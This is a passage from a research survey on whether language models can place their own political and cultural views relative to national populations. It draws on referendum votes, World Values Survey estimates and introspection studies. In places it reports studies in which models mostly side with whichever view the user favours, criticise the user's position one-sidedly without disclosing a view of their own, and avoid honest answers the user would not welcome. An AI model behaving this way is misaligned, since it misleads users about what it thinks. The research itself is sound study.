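Barmettler suspects that models support progressive principles but are more cautious about actual bills that carry costs. Left-wing parties call for change more often, so a model that rejects more proposals will agree with them less often, even if it is no more right-wing. Grok 4.20 voted no on 45 of the 48 proposals and Mistral Large on 40, and both rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates.

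This explanation fits those two models well, but it is less convincing for the others, whose yes and no votes were roughly balanced. Smartvote is also not very abstract. One of its questions is whether Switzerland should introduce a minimum wage of 4,000 francs a month. The two sources cover different topics, and one allows four answers while the other allows two. Barmettler argues that a cruder scale can lower agreement but can't change which party a model agrees with most. The selection of topics could change that, because the proposals that reach a national vote are not a random sample of political questions.

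One great advantage of the ballots is that they give the exact population distribution. GPT-5.4 voted with the majority of Swiss voters on 47 of the 48 proposals, and Grok on 29. Some of this agreement may come from memory, because news reports of the results were probably in the training data. Barmettler found no significant drop in agreement on votes held after a model's release, but there were few such votes. A model could therefore be right to say both that it is left of the Swiss parliament and that it votes with the Swiss public.

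### The language of the question

Switzerland publishes its voting booklets in its four national languages, so Barmettler could ask the same questions in German, French, Italian and Romansh. GPT-5.4 voted the same way in all four languages on 98% of the proposals, Claude Opus 4.6 on 94%, Llama 4 Maverick on 58% and Mistral Large on 50%. Llama voted yes on 54% of proposals in French and 94% in Italian. Mistral voted yes on 17% in German and 82% in Romansh, but it refused so many of the Romansh questions that the Romansh figure is based on about 28 answers.

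Asking models about Swiss votes in French did not seem to make them answer more like French-speaking voters. French- and German-speaking cantons often vote differently, but the differences between the models' French and German answers did not match those between the cantons, at least as far as 48 votes can show. Durmus and colleagues had similarly found that asking questions in Russian did not produce the opinions of Russians.

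International disputes may be an exception. Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, found that in disputes between countries with different languages, models tend to support the side whose language the user writes in. Not every position shifted, though. For example, no prompting technique they tried changed the models' stance on the blockade of Qatar.

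For the strongest models, the language used may matter little on domestic policy. For other models, self-placements in Italian and French could differ and both be accurate, because the model's answers differ between the two languages.

### Models trained not to take sides

In many conversations, a model gives no position, partly because developers intend this. Anthropic wants Claude to avoid unsolicited political opinions because, in its view, a model that favours one side fails to respect users' independence. Political pressure also encourages neutrality. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic was publicizing Claude's even-handedness while the Trump administration campaigned against "woke AI", including through an executive order on what federal agencies may buy.

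Models with such policies still differ in how reticent they are. In a 2026 *Washington Post* test reported by The Decoder, Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides 93% of the time, while GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers and Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 43%. In a statement carried by Jewish World Review, Anthropic objected that the test did not reflect how most people use Claude. Reticence can also depend on minor details of the prompt. In Barmettler's experiment, Gemini 3.1 Pro refused to vote on 98% of the Swiss proposals when given a short German summary, but on only 13% when given the full booklet.

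Test format affects answers so much that some researchers doubt whether the left lean is an opinion at all. Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, compared Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, before and after post-training. She gave both versions 84 unfinished sentences, such as "Medicare for All would". Before post-training, the model completed them in a partisan voice, sometimes left-wing and sometimes right-wing. Afterwards, it gave balanced summaries on every political topic. Tam argues that a questionnaire which allows only "agree" or "disagree" rules out the balanced answer such a model would normally give, and that its forced choices may lean left without reflecting any underlying orientation. This explanation would be reasonable for a model whose forced answers were close to arbitrary, but it fits poorly with models that repeatedly give the same forced answer.

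Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026), in *Advising or Convincing?*, looked at both kinds of model side by side. They took 220 contested questions, each with two opposing answers, and first made six recent models choose, six times per question. In fresh conversations, they then had a user ask for help with the same question while leaning towards one side or the other. Two other models scored each reply from −4 to +4, which Pradhan and colleagues turned into a scale where positive numbers favour the side the model had chosen. If *a* is the score when the user leans towards the model's side and *b* the score when the user leans against it, then

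own influence = (a + b) / 2

ask influence = (a − b) / 2

A model that always backs the user scores 4 and −4, which gives an own influence of 0 and an ask influence of 4. A model that backs its own side no matter who asks scores 4 both times, which gives an own influence of 4 and an ask influence of 0. A model that never takes a side has 0 for both influences.

On public policy, Claude Sonnet 5 and Muse Glimmer 30B scored close to 0 on both measures, and each gave no verdict in about 88% of its replies. But when Pradhan and colleagues made them choose, Muse took a strong position on 73% of the policy questions and Sonnet on only 4%. Muse did not state a view of its own in any of its 282 scored policy replies.

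A refusal to take sides therefore doesn't show whether a model has a firm view. If both models told a user that they had no firm view on immigration, Sonnet would usually be about right and Muse would usually be wrong. The only way to tell them apart is to make them choose, which their developers have trained them not to do in ordinary use. Role-play may also draw out a position. *PoliticsBench* (2026) found that models rarely took a stance on plain political statements, but that several took firmer stances as a role-play went on. However, a stance taken in a role-play reflects at least partly the role the model is playing.

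### Stated and revealed preferences

The positions discussed so far have mostly been *stated preferences*, meaning answers to questions about opinions. Economists distinguish these from *revealed preferences*, which they infer from what people choose when they have to give something up. For example, someone may say that they care about the environment and still fly every month. A model's revealed preferences are those shown by its choices in concrete situations. If these differ from its stated preferences, it isn't obvious which of the two a self-placement should describe.

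Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, measured the difference with 23 general questions, each paired with a set of concrete cases. One general question is whether it is morally acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. In the matching cases, a self-driving car will hit five pedestrians unless it swerves into one other person, or into two. The deviation for each question is

D = |P(principle, given the case) − P(principle, in general)|

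where the first term is how often the model follows a principle in the concrete cases and the second is how often it endorses the same principle across ten wordings of the general question. D is 0 if the model is consistent and 1 if it reverses itself completely. The mean was 0.37 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, but it varied enormously between questions. On one question about risk, GPT-4.1 reached 1.

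Some of this gap comes from the choice of questions. In one pair, Gu and colleagues ask whether people put looks before money when choosing a partner, then tell the model that it is Peter and must choose between Veronica and Flora. A model that says people put looks first and then picks the richer Veronica hasn't contradicted itself, because the first question is about people in general and the second is about one character. Someone could also consistently accept sacrificing one person to save five but reject sacrificing two, since that is a worse trade.

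The answers a model is allowed to give matter at least as much. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) compared the stated and revealed preferences of 24 models by ranking 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, in two ways. The stated rankings came from asking the models to choose between the values two at a time, and the revealed rankings came from their choices in 3,000 moral dilemmas. When models had to pick a side in both tasks, the match between the two rankings varied widely from model to model. The researchers then let the models answer "equal preference" or "depends" in the pairwise choices only, and discarded those answers. The match improved across the models. For Llama 3.1 405B, the rank correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7.

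The reason seems to be that forced choices contain a lot of noise. When allowed to answer neutrally, the models did so in at least 48% of the comparisons between values, and one did so every time. With those weak preferences removed, the ranking predicted the models' choices much better. But when Mahajan and colleagues also allowed neutral answers in the dilemmas, the correlation for many models dropped to around zero or below, because too few clear choices were left to produce a ranking. The same model can therefore look fairly consistent or not consistent at all, depending on where the tester allows it to abstain.

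Mahajan and colleagues tested whether reminding models of their stated values would make them more consistent, by putting each model's own ranking of values into its instructions before the dilemmas. The results were erratic, and the Claude models became less consistent with their stated values.

*Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (Andric, 2025) compares how models describe themselves with how they choose. Andric had 24 models rate their own altruism with 15 questions and then choose between a selfish and a generous option in 17 situations, such as whether to spend a free Saturday resting or helping a neighbour move. On average, the models rated themselves at 77.5% altruism, but their choices scored 65.6%. Three quarters of them rated themselves at least 5 points higher than their choices scored. Grok 4 Fast rated itself at 89% and scored 56%, while GPT-4o was nearly accurate, at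 73% and 71%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a small Llama model rated themselves lower than their choices scored.

The size of the gap may be misleading, because the two percentages measure different things. The 77.5% is an average self-rating of 5.65 on a scale from 1 to 7, converted so that 1 becomes 0% and 7 becomes 100%. It is not a prediction that the models will be generous in 77.5% of a particular set of dilemmas, and harder sacrifices would have widened the gap without any change in the models. Andric also told the models that they were advising a friend, so the choices show what they recommend to others. Comparing how the models rank on the two measures is a better test, because rankings don't depend on the units. Models that claimed more altruism tended to show more, with a correlation of 0.36, but 24 models are too few to rule out chance.

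### When self-descriptions match behaviour

*The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025), an earlier and broader study, was more pessimistic. It gave 12 post-trained models a standard personality questionnaire and another on self-control, then tested them on tasks from psychology. One task was a card game that measured risk-taking. In another, the model answered a moral dilemma and could change its answer after a user disagreed. Only about 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant, and 52% of those went in the direction found in research on people, compared with 50% expected by chance. Telling a model to be agreeable made it describe itself as much more agreeable but had no measurable effect on how often it gave in to users. Han and colleagues conclude that post-training teaches models to describe themselves coherently without making their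 behavior match.

Many of the same researchers later came to a more qualified view. Broad traits predict particular actions poorly even in people, with correlations that rarely exceed 0.20, so the personality questionnaire may have been the problem. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) replaced it with questions about the specific behaviour, such as whether the model intends to turn over cards carefully in this game. They tested 11 models. When the questions and the task came in the same conversation, the correlation between answers and behaviour averaged 0.40 over three tasks, within the range found for people. The personality questionnaire still predicted almost nothing.

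Self-reports tracked behaviour closely in Claude 4.5 Haiku (0.75) but ran opposite to it in Claude 3.7 Sonnet (−0.53). On a fourth task, which measured social stereotypes, models produced more stereotyped associations when they had declared a stronger intention to avoid them. Kocielnik and colleagues expected this reversal because similar ones occur in people, but it would still mislead a tester who believed the self-reports.

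The more important result came from putting the questions and the task in different conversations. The link then held for stereotypes and partly for honesty, but collapsed for giving in to users. Kocielnik and colleagues' explanation is that training largely fixes a model's stereotyped associations, so they are the same in every conversation and a self-report can track them. Whether a model gives in to a user, they argue, depends much more on what is already in the conversation, including what the model has just said about itself. So in the first set-up, part of the agreement arose because the self-report influenced the behaviour rather than describing an existing tendency.

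The same could happen with opinions. If a tester asks a model whether it is to the left of most Americans and then puts a survey question to it in the same chat, the model may choose an answer that fits what it has just claimed. The self-placement would look accurate for the wrong reason. The two have to come from separate conversations. (Whether models can forecast their own behaviour is a separate question, with its own experiments.)

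Models' preferences about specific things are more consistent than their personality traits. Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, asked five leading models which of two entities they preferred, for every pair in a list of 72, and separately had them rank half of the list. The two orderings agreed closely, with rank correlations of 0.91 to 0.92. In new conversations, users asked the models which of two entities to donate to. The advice followed the models' preferences even more closely, at 0.94 to 0.98, although nobody had told the models to act on them.

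That is less surprising than it sounds, because "which do you prefer?" and "which should I give to?" are nearly the same question. The prompt also acknowledged that the decision was subjective, which Slama and colleagues concede may have encouraged the models to use their preferences. The results for refusals are more informative, because they show that even declining to choose can reveal something about a model's preferences. All five models refused more often when the choice involved entities they ranked low. Three of them also gave different reasons for refusing. They almost always called the choice a personal decision when it involved the entities they ranked highest, but cited neutrality in more than a quarter of refusals involving those they ranked lowest.

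The preferences had much less effect on how well the models worked. Users told the models that correct answers on a reading test would win money for a particular entity. Two models did slightly better for entities they preferred, one did slightly worse, and two showed no clear difference. Slama and colleagues report that both improvements were below one percentage point. They found no effect on longer tasks that required models to use tools.

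Other recent work also finds that the preferences models express when questioned do not reliably carry over to their behavior. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), rankings built from seven models' choices between pairs of outcomes correctly predicted 92% of their further choices about policy, but the outcomes that models ranked highly did not reliably work as incentives. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) found that preferences from standard questionnaires did not consistently account for how models play strategic games. Models do act on some preferences. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made 20 models choose between tasks and then carry out the one they chose, and found that models avoid questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. However, a preference for some tasks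 over others is little evidence of where a model stands on taxes or abortion.

A model's advice on contested questions, the kind of conduct that matters most here, often departs from its own choice. On public policy, Pradhan and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Terra, Ministral 14B and Qwen3.8-27B mostly backed whichever side the user favoured, while Grok 4.6 leaned more towards its own. Across all 220 questions, 46% of replies criticized the user's position one-sidedly when the user leaned towards the side the model had not chosen, compared with 16% when user and model agreed. In 85% of these one-sided criticisms, the model did not mention having a view of its own.

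### Which view a self-placement should describe

A model's stated position is still the best candidate. A survey records what people say when an interviewer asks them, not how they behave afterwards, so the like-for-like comparison is with the model's answer to the same question. A model's conduct should be compared with human conduct, which is possible only where records of human conduct exist, as they do for Swiss referendums. Given the studies of revealed preference, users should be cautious about inferring a model's conduct from its stated position. If a model correctly reports being more supportive of immigration than most Canadians, a user still can't infer from that report what advice it will give to a Canadian who opposes immigration.

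A reasonable default is the answer a model gives in a fresh conversation to someone who has said nothing about themselves. Törnberg and Schimmel are right that this isn't a neutral setting, but the students, retirees and ordinary Americans in their experiment got much the same answers, so it represents what many real users see. There is also some evidence that the default answer is more than one response among many. Pradhan and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of Ministral 14B while users were asking it about policy. Ministral's replies followed the users' leanings almost perfectly, yet the classifier predicted with 88% accuracy, against a baseline of 53%, which side the model took when forced to choose. The model still had a position to report, even though its replies didn't show it. Ministral is one small model, but similar tests on two other open models also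 did well above chance.

When a model reports its default position, it should have the same answer options as the people surveyed, including "don't know" if they had it, because Mahajan and colleagues' results show how much a neutral option can change. If the model would normally decline to answer and chose only because it had to, it should say so. It should also name the language used, at least if its answers differ across languages as much as Mistral Large's do. If its answers change with the user's politics, it should report both its default position and the range of its answers across users, because an average of the two would be a position that no user ever encounters.

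A user may ask about an answer the model has just given, which can differ from its default answer. Suppose a model's default answer to the statement used for the invented country A is "somewhat agree", at the 55th percentile. A user says they are firmly against the statement and asks for the model's view, and the model replies that it somewhat disagrees, which is at percentile 22.5. If the user then asks how common that view is in A, the model should give the position of the answer it just gave, 22.5, rather than 55, the position of its default answer. It should add that it usually gives a different answer.

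## What models know about opinion in different countries

To compare its own views with those of people in a country such as Egypt or Japan, a model also has to know how people there answer the same question. Researchers can test this knowledge separately from the model's own views. They name a country, show the model a survey question, ask what percentage of people there would choose each answer, and compare its estimates with the survey results.

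### Asking for percentages

In *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, Daryani, Bogen and Daepp begin a typical prompt with "Consider adults living in Argentina in 2017" and then give a question from the World Values Survey, such as how justifiable homosexuality is on a scale from 1 to 10. The model writes a probability for each of the ten answers. The researchers ask the model every question ten times and average the results.

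A prompt like this, which asks for a forecast, usually works better than other ways of mentioning a country. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) compared three kinds of prompt, using 101 World Values Survey questions and 13 combinations of language and country. The prompts told the model that the user came from the country, had it answer as a person from there, or had it predict how such a person would answer. The model gave a single answer each time, which was scored by its distance from the real distribution on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-5.4's answers were 0.343 away with no country named, 0.336 when the prompt mentioned the user's country, 0.313 with role-play and 0.270 with forecasting. Forecasting also worked best for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B, but the three prompts worked about equally well for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

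Even a perfect forecaster could not score 0 on this measure, because a single answer can't match a population whose answers are split. The figures are therefore useful for comparing prompts but not for measuring a model's knowledge. The gains were largest on topics such as religion and gender roles, and small on democracy and trust in institutions.

Meister and colleagues' finding that written percentages are more accurate than simulated answers also holds when a model answers as individual members of a group. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (Gong, Sanders and Schneier, 2026) used 84 policy questions from the 2022 Cooperative Election Study, a survey of about 60,000 Americans. It sorted the respondents into 20 groups by race, gender and ideology. GPT-4o-mini, an older, cheap model, either wrote percentages for a group or answered 20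 times as one of its members. The written percentages were closer to the real distribution in 77% of the 1,680 comparisons. Their average error, measured as Wasserstein distance on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.09, compared with about 0.20 for the simulated individuals. *Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) also got its best matches to group opinion from written percentages, using ten open models and data from the United States and Germany.

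### Forty countries on the cultural map

Daryani and colleagues tested four current models (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Qwen3.6-Plus and Gemini 3.6 Flash) on 40 countries that the World Values Survey had covered at least three times between about 1999 and 2023. They used the ten indicators behind the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map. The map's traditional–secular axis draws on questions about God, abortion, national pride, respect for authority and what children should learn at home. The survival–self-expression axis draws on questions about happiness, trust in other people, homosexuality, signing petitions and national priorities.

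To place a country on the map, they turn each set of percentages into an average answer and rescale it:

component = (average answer − average of all respondents) / (standard deviation of all respondents)

They flip a component's sign where needed, so that higher always means more secular or more self-expressive, and then average the components for each axis. On the homosexuality question, for instance, all respondents together average 3.58, with a standard deviation of 3.21. If a model's percentages for some country implied an average of 6, the component would be (6 − 3.58) / 3.21, or 0.75. The real survey answers go through the same calculation, and the model's error is the distance between the two resulting points on the map.

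When the prompt named the country but no year, the average error was 0.153 for Gemini, 0.177 for Claude, 0.193 for GPT and 0.238 for Qwen. All four did clearly better than placing every country at the centre of the map, which would give an average error of about 0.40. When the prompt named no country, just "a population of adults", their answers were 0.49 to 0.62 away from the countries' real positions, which is worse than guessing the centre. These default answers seem to describe particular places. Uruguay and Argentina were among the five countries whose names changed the answer least for all four models, and the United States was among them for three. A user who asks how common a view is "among people" may therefore get an answer that describes somewhere like Uruguay.

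Accuracy varied more between countries than between models. Averaged over the four models, the error was 0.09 for Iran and 0.10 for Brazil, but 0.34 for Japan, 0.35 for South Korea and 0.40 for Thailand. The average error for Egypt was 0.30, but Gemini was off by 0.12 and Qwen by 0.48. Three of the models also rated countries as more self-expressive than they were in the surveys, by 0.04 (Claude) to 0.12 (Qwen), but Gemini did not. Claude's estimates on the traditional–secular axis had only 65% of the real spread between countries.

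These results are good for the map, but they don't guarantee a good estimate for any one question. Each axis averages several answers, so a model could place a country correctly while overestimating how many people there accept homosexuality and underestimating how many trust strangers.

### Old pictures of changing countries

In the same experiment, the model did less well with change over time. Daryani and colleagues looked at the 36 countries whose survey results had changed noticeably. When the prompt gave no year, the model's estimate for a country was often closer to an older survey than to the latest one.

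| Model | Countries where the latest survey was the closest | Average lag behind the latest survey | Share of real change captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 56% | 4.5 years | 56% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 58% | 4.7 years | 68% |
| GPT-5.5 | 42% | 6.0 years | 58% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 36% | 7.0 years | 45% |

(The last column covers the ten countries that moved steadily in one direction, and gives the median.)

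Some of this lag is probably noise. Random errors in a model's estimates can make an older survey the closest match, but no survey is newer than the latest one, so these errors alone would produce an average lag above zero. Claude's estimates were almost as close to the previous survey as to the latest one, with average distances of 0.184 and 0.180. The 7.0-year lag is therefore weaker evidence of outdated knowledge than it appears.

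However, the lag is measured from the latest survey, not from today. The last World Values Survey in the data dates from 2017 for the United States and 2018 for Egypt. If a model's estimate for Egypt matched the 2013 survey, it would now be 13 years old. The age of the surveys also makes the test less certain, because a model that accurately described American opinion in 2026 would score worse for it. Real change since the last survey might explain why three models put countries too far towards self-expression, since most countries were moving in that direction. But a model that reflected such change should be closer to the latest survey than to earlier ones, and these three often aren't.

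When Daryani and colleagues added the year of the latest survey to the prompt, the average error changed by less than 0.01 for every model. Adding "in 2026" to a question is therefore unlikely to make the answer more current.

Models also understated change in the ten countries that moved steadily, such as Germany, Brazil and Turkey, reproducing between 45% and 68% of it. In four countries that barely moved, including Russia and the Philippines, every model produced more change than the surveys show. Both errors would occur if models applied the same general story of modernization to every country, and Daryani and colleagues tested for this. They compared the direction of each change in a model's account with the country's real change over the same years, then shuffled the model's changes among the periods and compared again. A model that reproduces only the general trend should match equally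 well after shuffling, and Qwen did. Gemini matched better with its changes in the original order in every version of the test, while Claude and GPT did so in only some versions.

Models have the most trouble with countries where opinion reversed direction. This happened in six of the 40 countries: India, Indonesia, Japan, Jordan, South Korea and Zimbabwe. With four models, there were 24 chances to reproduce a reversal. The model's estimates turned sharply at the right time in seven of them, but in only four of those seven was the shift at least half as large as the real one. Claude's estimates for Zimbabwe turned at the right time, but the shift was 19% as large as the real one. Qwen's estimates never turned sharply.

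### What people think and what they believe others think

Another way to misjudge public opinion is to confuse what people in Peru think with what they believe other Peruvians think. In 2021 and 2022, the Global Climate Change Survey asked nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries whether they would give 1% of their household income every month to fight global warming, and what share of others in their country they thought would. Worldwide, 69% were willing, but people thought only 43% of others were.

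*Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (Powdthavee and Geiger, 2026) had four older models estimate people's average guess, in each country, of how many others were willing to support climate action. Given only the country's name, Claude 3.5 Haiku was off by 7.6 percentage points on average, Llama 4 Maverick by 8.1, GPT-4o mini by 9.0 and Gemini 2.5 Flash by 13.0. When the prompt also included the share of people who were willing themselves, the average error fell to about 5.4 points for Claude and Llama. It rose to 13.8 for GPT and 14.9 for Gemini, because their estimates stayed too close to that share.

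The study's headline result is a correlation of 0.77 between Claude's estimates and the real gaps, calculated as actual willingness minus perceived willingness. This figure needs care because the prompt supplied actual willingness, so Claude had to estimate only perceived willingness. A simple regression on the same country data also predicted people's guesses about as well as Claude did (4.8 points of error against 4.6). The errors from prompts that gave only the country's name are more relevant to self-placement, but they still concern people's beliefs about others. Powdthavee and Geiger did not ask the models how many people were actually willing.

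That is the figure a self-placement needs. People write about what they assume everyone else thinks as well as about what they think themselves, so a model could pick up either. If it took the 43% for actual willingness, it would tell a user who was happy to pay that most people disagree, when more than two thirds are on the user's side. (People and models may also project their own views onto others, which is a separate source of error.)

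### Groups that are too uniform

Within a country, models' most common mistake is to make groups more uniform, and more different from each other, than they are. In the draft paper *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026) gave models the profiles of more than 17,000 Americans and had them answer 30 policy questions as each person. Gemini 3 Flash's median error was 7 percentage points for the whole public, but 20 for Democrats and 33 for Republicans, so its errors for the two parties must largely have cancelled out. Across all the models, the median error ranged from 8 to 21 points for Democrats and from 19 to 34 for Republicans. In Gong and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o-mini's written percentages were also slightly less accurate for conservatives than for moderates, with a difference in error of about 0.015 compared with an average error of 0.09.

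GPT-3.5 Turbo seems to have trouble with Republicans in general. Its average error was 30 points for Republicans as a whole and 27 for Black Republicans, which doesn't really support Shor and colleagues' conclusion that models fail with rare groups such as Black Republicans. More surprisingly, rearranging the facts in the same people's profiles could shift the model's estimate of support for a policy by ten points or more.

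Models can greatly exaggerate how much people's opinions depend on the groups they belong to. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) measured how much of the variation in survey answers group membership explains, for both real and simulated respondents. Americans' political views explain about 10% of the variation in real attitudes to gender roles, but 60–69% in the simulated ones. For confidence in banks, the figures are about 1.5% and up to 67%. In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026), a Claude model given only a voter's race, gender or education picked the same presidential candidate in all 20 attempts for every group. Longer profiles reduced the exaggeration but did not remove it.

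Other researchers find that models make populations too similar. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) reports this in its title, and Claude did the same on one axis of the cultural map. The two findings can both be true, because the share of variation that a group explains depends on how much people differ inside the groups as well as between them:

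share explained = variance between groups / (variance between groups + variance within groups)

A model can understate the differences between countries and stereotype the people within them at the same time. Suppose the real variance in opinion is 10 between countries and 90 within them, so country explains 10% of the total. If the model produces a variance of 4 between countries and only 2 within them, country explains 4 / 6, or 67%.

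Most of the evidence for stereotyping comes from models that play individuals. When models write percentages instead, they tend to err slightly the other way and overstate how much opinions vary. In Gong and colleagues' data, the simulated answers varied too little and the written percentages implied too much variation, but the first error was about ten times as large. Liu and colleagues' models also wrote distributions somewhat more even than the real ones. So a model that estimates percentages to locate its own views should avoid the worst of the stereotyping, but one that imagines a typical Republican probably won't.

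Models can also rely too heavily on a country's name. In *Signal or Spurious Cue?*, Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026) showed five models ten survey answers from a real person and had them forecast the person's answers to other questions. Adding the person's true country made the forecasts more accurate. In another condition, they added a country drawn at random from six. The forecasts moved towards that country's typical answers by about a fifth of the difference between the country and the average of all six. The forecasts moved just as far when the researchers told the models that the country was random and had nothing to do with the person.

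### Countries with less data

Models learn about countries from text, so they should probably know less about places that produce less of it, and there is some evidence that they do. In Powdthavee and Geiger's study, errors were larger in poorer countries and in those where fewer people use the internet, although neither factor explained more than about a quarter of the differences in error between countries. For everyday norms in 90 societies, the correlation between GPT-5's ratings and people's own was 0.89 in Western countries, 0.84 in Asia and 0.78 in Africa. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 also did worst in Africa, with correlations of 0.76.

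But the cultural map doesn't fit this explanation well. Models placed Iran and Kyrgyzstan accurately but placed Japan, South Korea and Taiwan poorly, even though those three are rich countries with a great deal of text online. Daryani and colleagues conclude that the quantity of data can't be the whole reason, and nobody seems to have a good account of what the other causes are.

Surveys of people can also lack data, most often on sensitive questions in authoritarian, religious and post-conflict societies. Egypt's place on the map is calculated without the questions on homosexuality, abortion and the importance of God, because at least one round of the survey there had too few answers to them. China's is calculated without the questions on God, religious faith and petitions. A model asked how Egyptians see abortion will still give percentages, perhaps as readily as it does for Germans, but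 a tester has much less data to check them against.

### Whether good scores come from memory

Models train on web text, which includes survey results. A model that gives accurate percentages for Brazil may have inferred them from other information about Brazilians, or it may have reproduced them from survey results in its training data.

Asking a model whether it recalled or inferred its estimates is of little use. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) asked three models to recall published results from the 2022 General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, and all three said every time that they could not. *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (2026) got the same reply in all 180 attempts, for surveys from several countries. Yet on one set of American questions,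 these models' estimates had less than a third of the error of the best constant guess. When asked for the source of their estimates, the models named the right survey or organization in 30 of 90 replies, but never for the American questions, which they often credited to Pew. Training can presumably leave a model with the right number without its source, but the models may also have inferred the figures.

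In a more indirect test, Powdthavee and Geiger swapped countries' names but left the rest of the description unchanged, reasoning that if a model relied on memory, its estimates would follow the name. The estimates hardly changed. However, the prompts also gave the country's income, religiosity and actual willingness to pay, so the models could produce an estimate largely without using the name. The test doesn't show how they produce one from the name alone. GPT-4o mini provides slightly better evidence against recall, because its training data reportedly ends in October 2023, before the survey's results appeared. Given only the name, its estimates were still within 9 points on average, not much worse than those of Claude and Llama, whose training data ends later.

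The results of the cultural map are evidence against word-for-word recall. A model that had memorized the tables for each round of the World Values Survey should do better when given the year, but naming the year made no difference. A model could still have learned the general level of a country's results without the dates, and all the surveys in that study are old enough to have been in the training data.

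Only polls conducted after a model was trained can rule out memory. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (2026) assembled 250 questions from such polls to test sixteen models. Nine pollsters in nine countries conducted the polls between 1 October and 6 November 2026. For values, which change more slowly, the eighth wave of the World Values Survey could serve the same purpose for any model that finished training before the results were published.

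It may not matter to users whether a model remembers a correct figure or infers it, but it matters to testers, because a score on well-known survey questions may overstate how well the model would do on a question no one has asked, or on one where opinion has changed since the last published results. Developers who train models on survey data to improve their estimates have the same problem.

### How a population error moves a percentile

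A model might know its own answer to the statement used for the invented country A but be wrong about how people there answer. It might underestimate how much their answers vary, or its information might date from before people there came to agree with the statement.

| Estimate | Shares, from strongly disagree to strongly agree | Alignment score with the survey | Percentile of "somewhat agree" | Percentile of "strongly agree" |
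|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey result | 10%, 25%, 40%, 25% | 1.00 | 55 | 87.5 |
| Too little spread | 0%, 20%, 70%, 10% | 0.87 | 55 | 95 |
| Out of date | 20%, 35%, 30%, 15% | 0.87 | 70 | 92.5 |

Both wrong estimates are equally far from the survey by the usual measure. If the model answers "somewhat agree", the estimate with too little spread still gives exactly the right percentile, because it shifts people from both ends toward the middle by amounts that cancel out. The outdated estimate gives 20 + 35 + 15 = 70, so the model would describe itself as well to the agreeing side of the country when it is close to the middle. If the model answers "strongly agree", the estimate with too little spread is further off than the outdated one, because it omits most of the people who share that answer.

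## Whether a model can predict its own next answer

To compare its views with those of Egyptians, a model must accurately predict its own answers as well as theirs. The narrowest form of this *self-prediction* concerns a single prompt, such as one survey question. Researchers can score the prediction by asking the same model the question in a separate conversation.

### What another model could have guessed

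A person knows whether she is hungry without observing herself, while everyone else has to infer it from what she says and does. Philosophers call this way of knowing one's own states *privileged access*, and learning about oneself this way is introspection. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for privileged access in a language model. Someone who sees only the model's input and output can't reliably work out a particular fact about the model, but the model can, because its internal states encode that fact.

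The usual test is to give a second model the same outside evidence and see whether it predicts the first model's answer as well as the first model does. A correct self-report isn't enough, because models are trained on a great deal of text about chatbots. A model that predicts it would give a balanced answer on abortion may only be describing what assistants usually do. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, compare such cases to a person who has their temperature taken while asleep and reads the thermometer on waking. That person can correctly report a fever, but anyone else in the room could do the same by reading the thermometer.

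Whether a model predicts its answers by describing itself or the typical assistant matters mainly when the model is unusual. In Pradhan and colleagues' test, Muse Glimmer 30B usually took a strong position on public policy when it had to choose a side, and Claude Sonnet 5 rarely did. A description of the typical assistant would be badly wrong for at least one of these models.

Even facts about a model's internal activity can sometimes be predicted without access to it. In one published test, models learned from examples to predict labels that researchers had computed from the models' own internal activity, which looks like introspection. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) found that simple classifiers could predict such labels at least as well from the input words alone. When they scrambled the labels to break their link with the text's meaning, the models did little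 better than always giving the most common label.

### Predicting hypothetical answers

The best-known evidence for privileged access comes from *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024), which tested models that are now old, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. The researchers asked each model to predict a property of its response to a hypothetical prompt, such as the second character it would write if asked to complete "Near the summits of Mount". If the model would write "Fuji", the correct prediction is "u". They also asked whether its next number in a sequence would be even, and whether its business advice would favour making more money.

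Asking about a property of the response matters because a model asked only "what would you say?" could ignore the hypothetical and respond to the prompt as usual. The models also had to answer immediately, without writing out any reasoning.

Before fine-tuning, the models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer to each type of question. Binder and colleagues fine-tuned each model on 30,000 hypothetical questions, paired with the correct properties of its own responses. On tasks left out of this training, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4%.

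This improvement alone doesn't show introspection, because the model could have learned patterns from the examples. The researchers therefore trained a second model to predict the first model's behaviour, using the same number and mix of examples of that behaviour.

| Model to predict | Accuracy of its own predictions | Accuracy of the other model's predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
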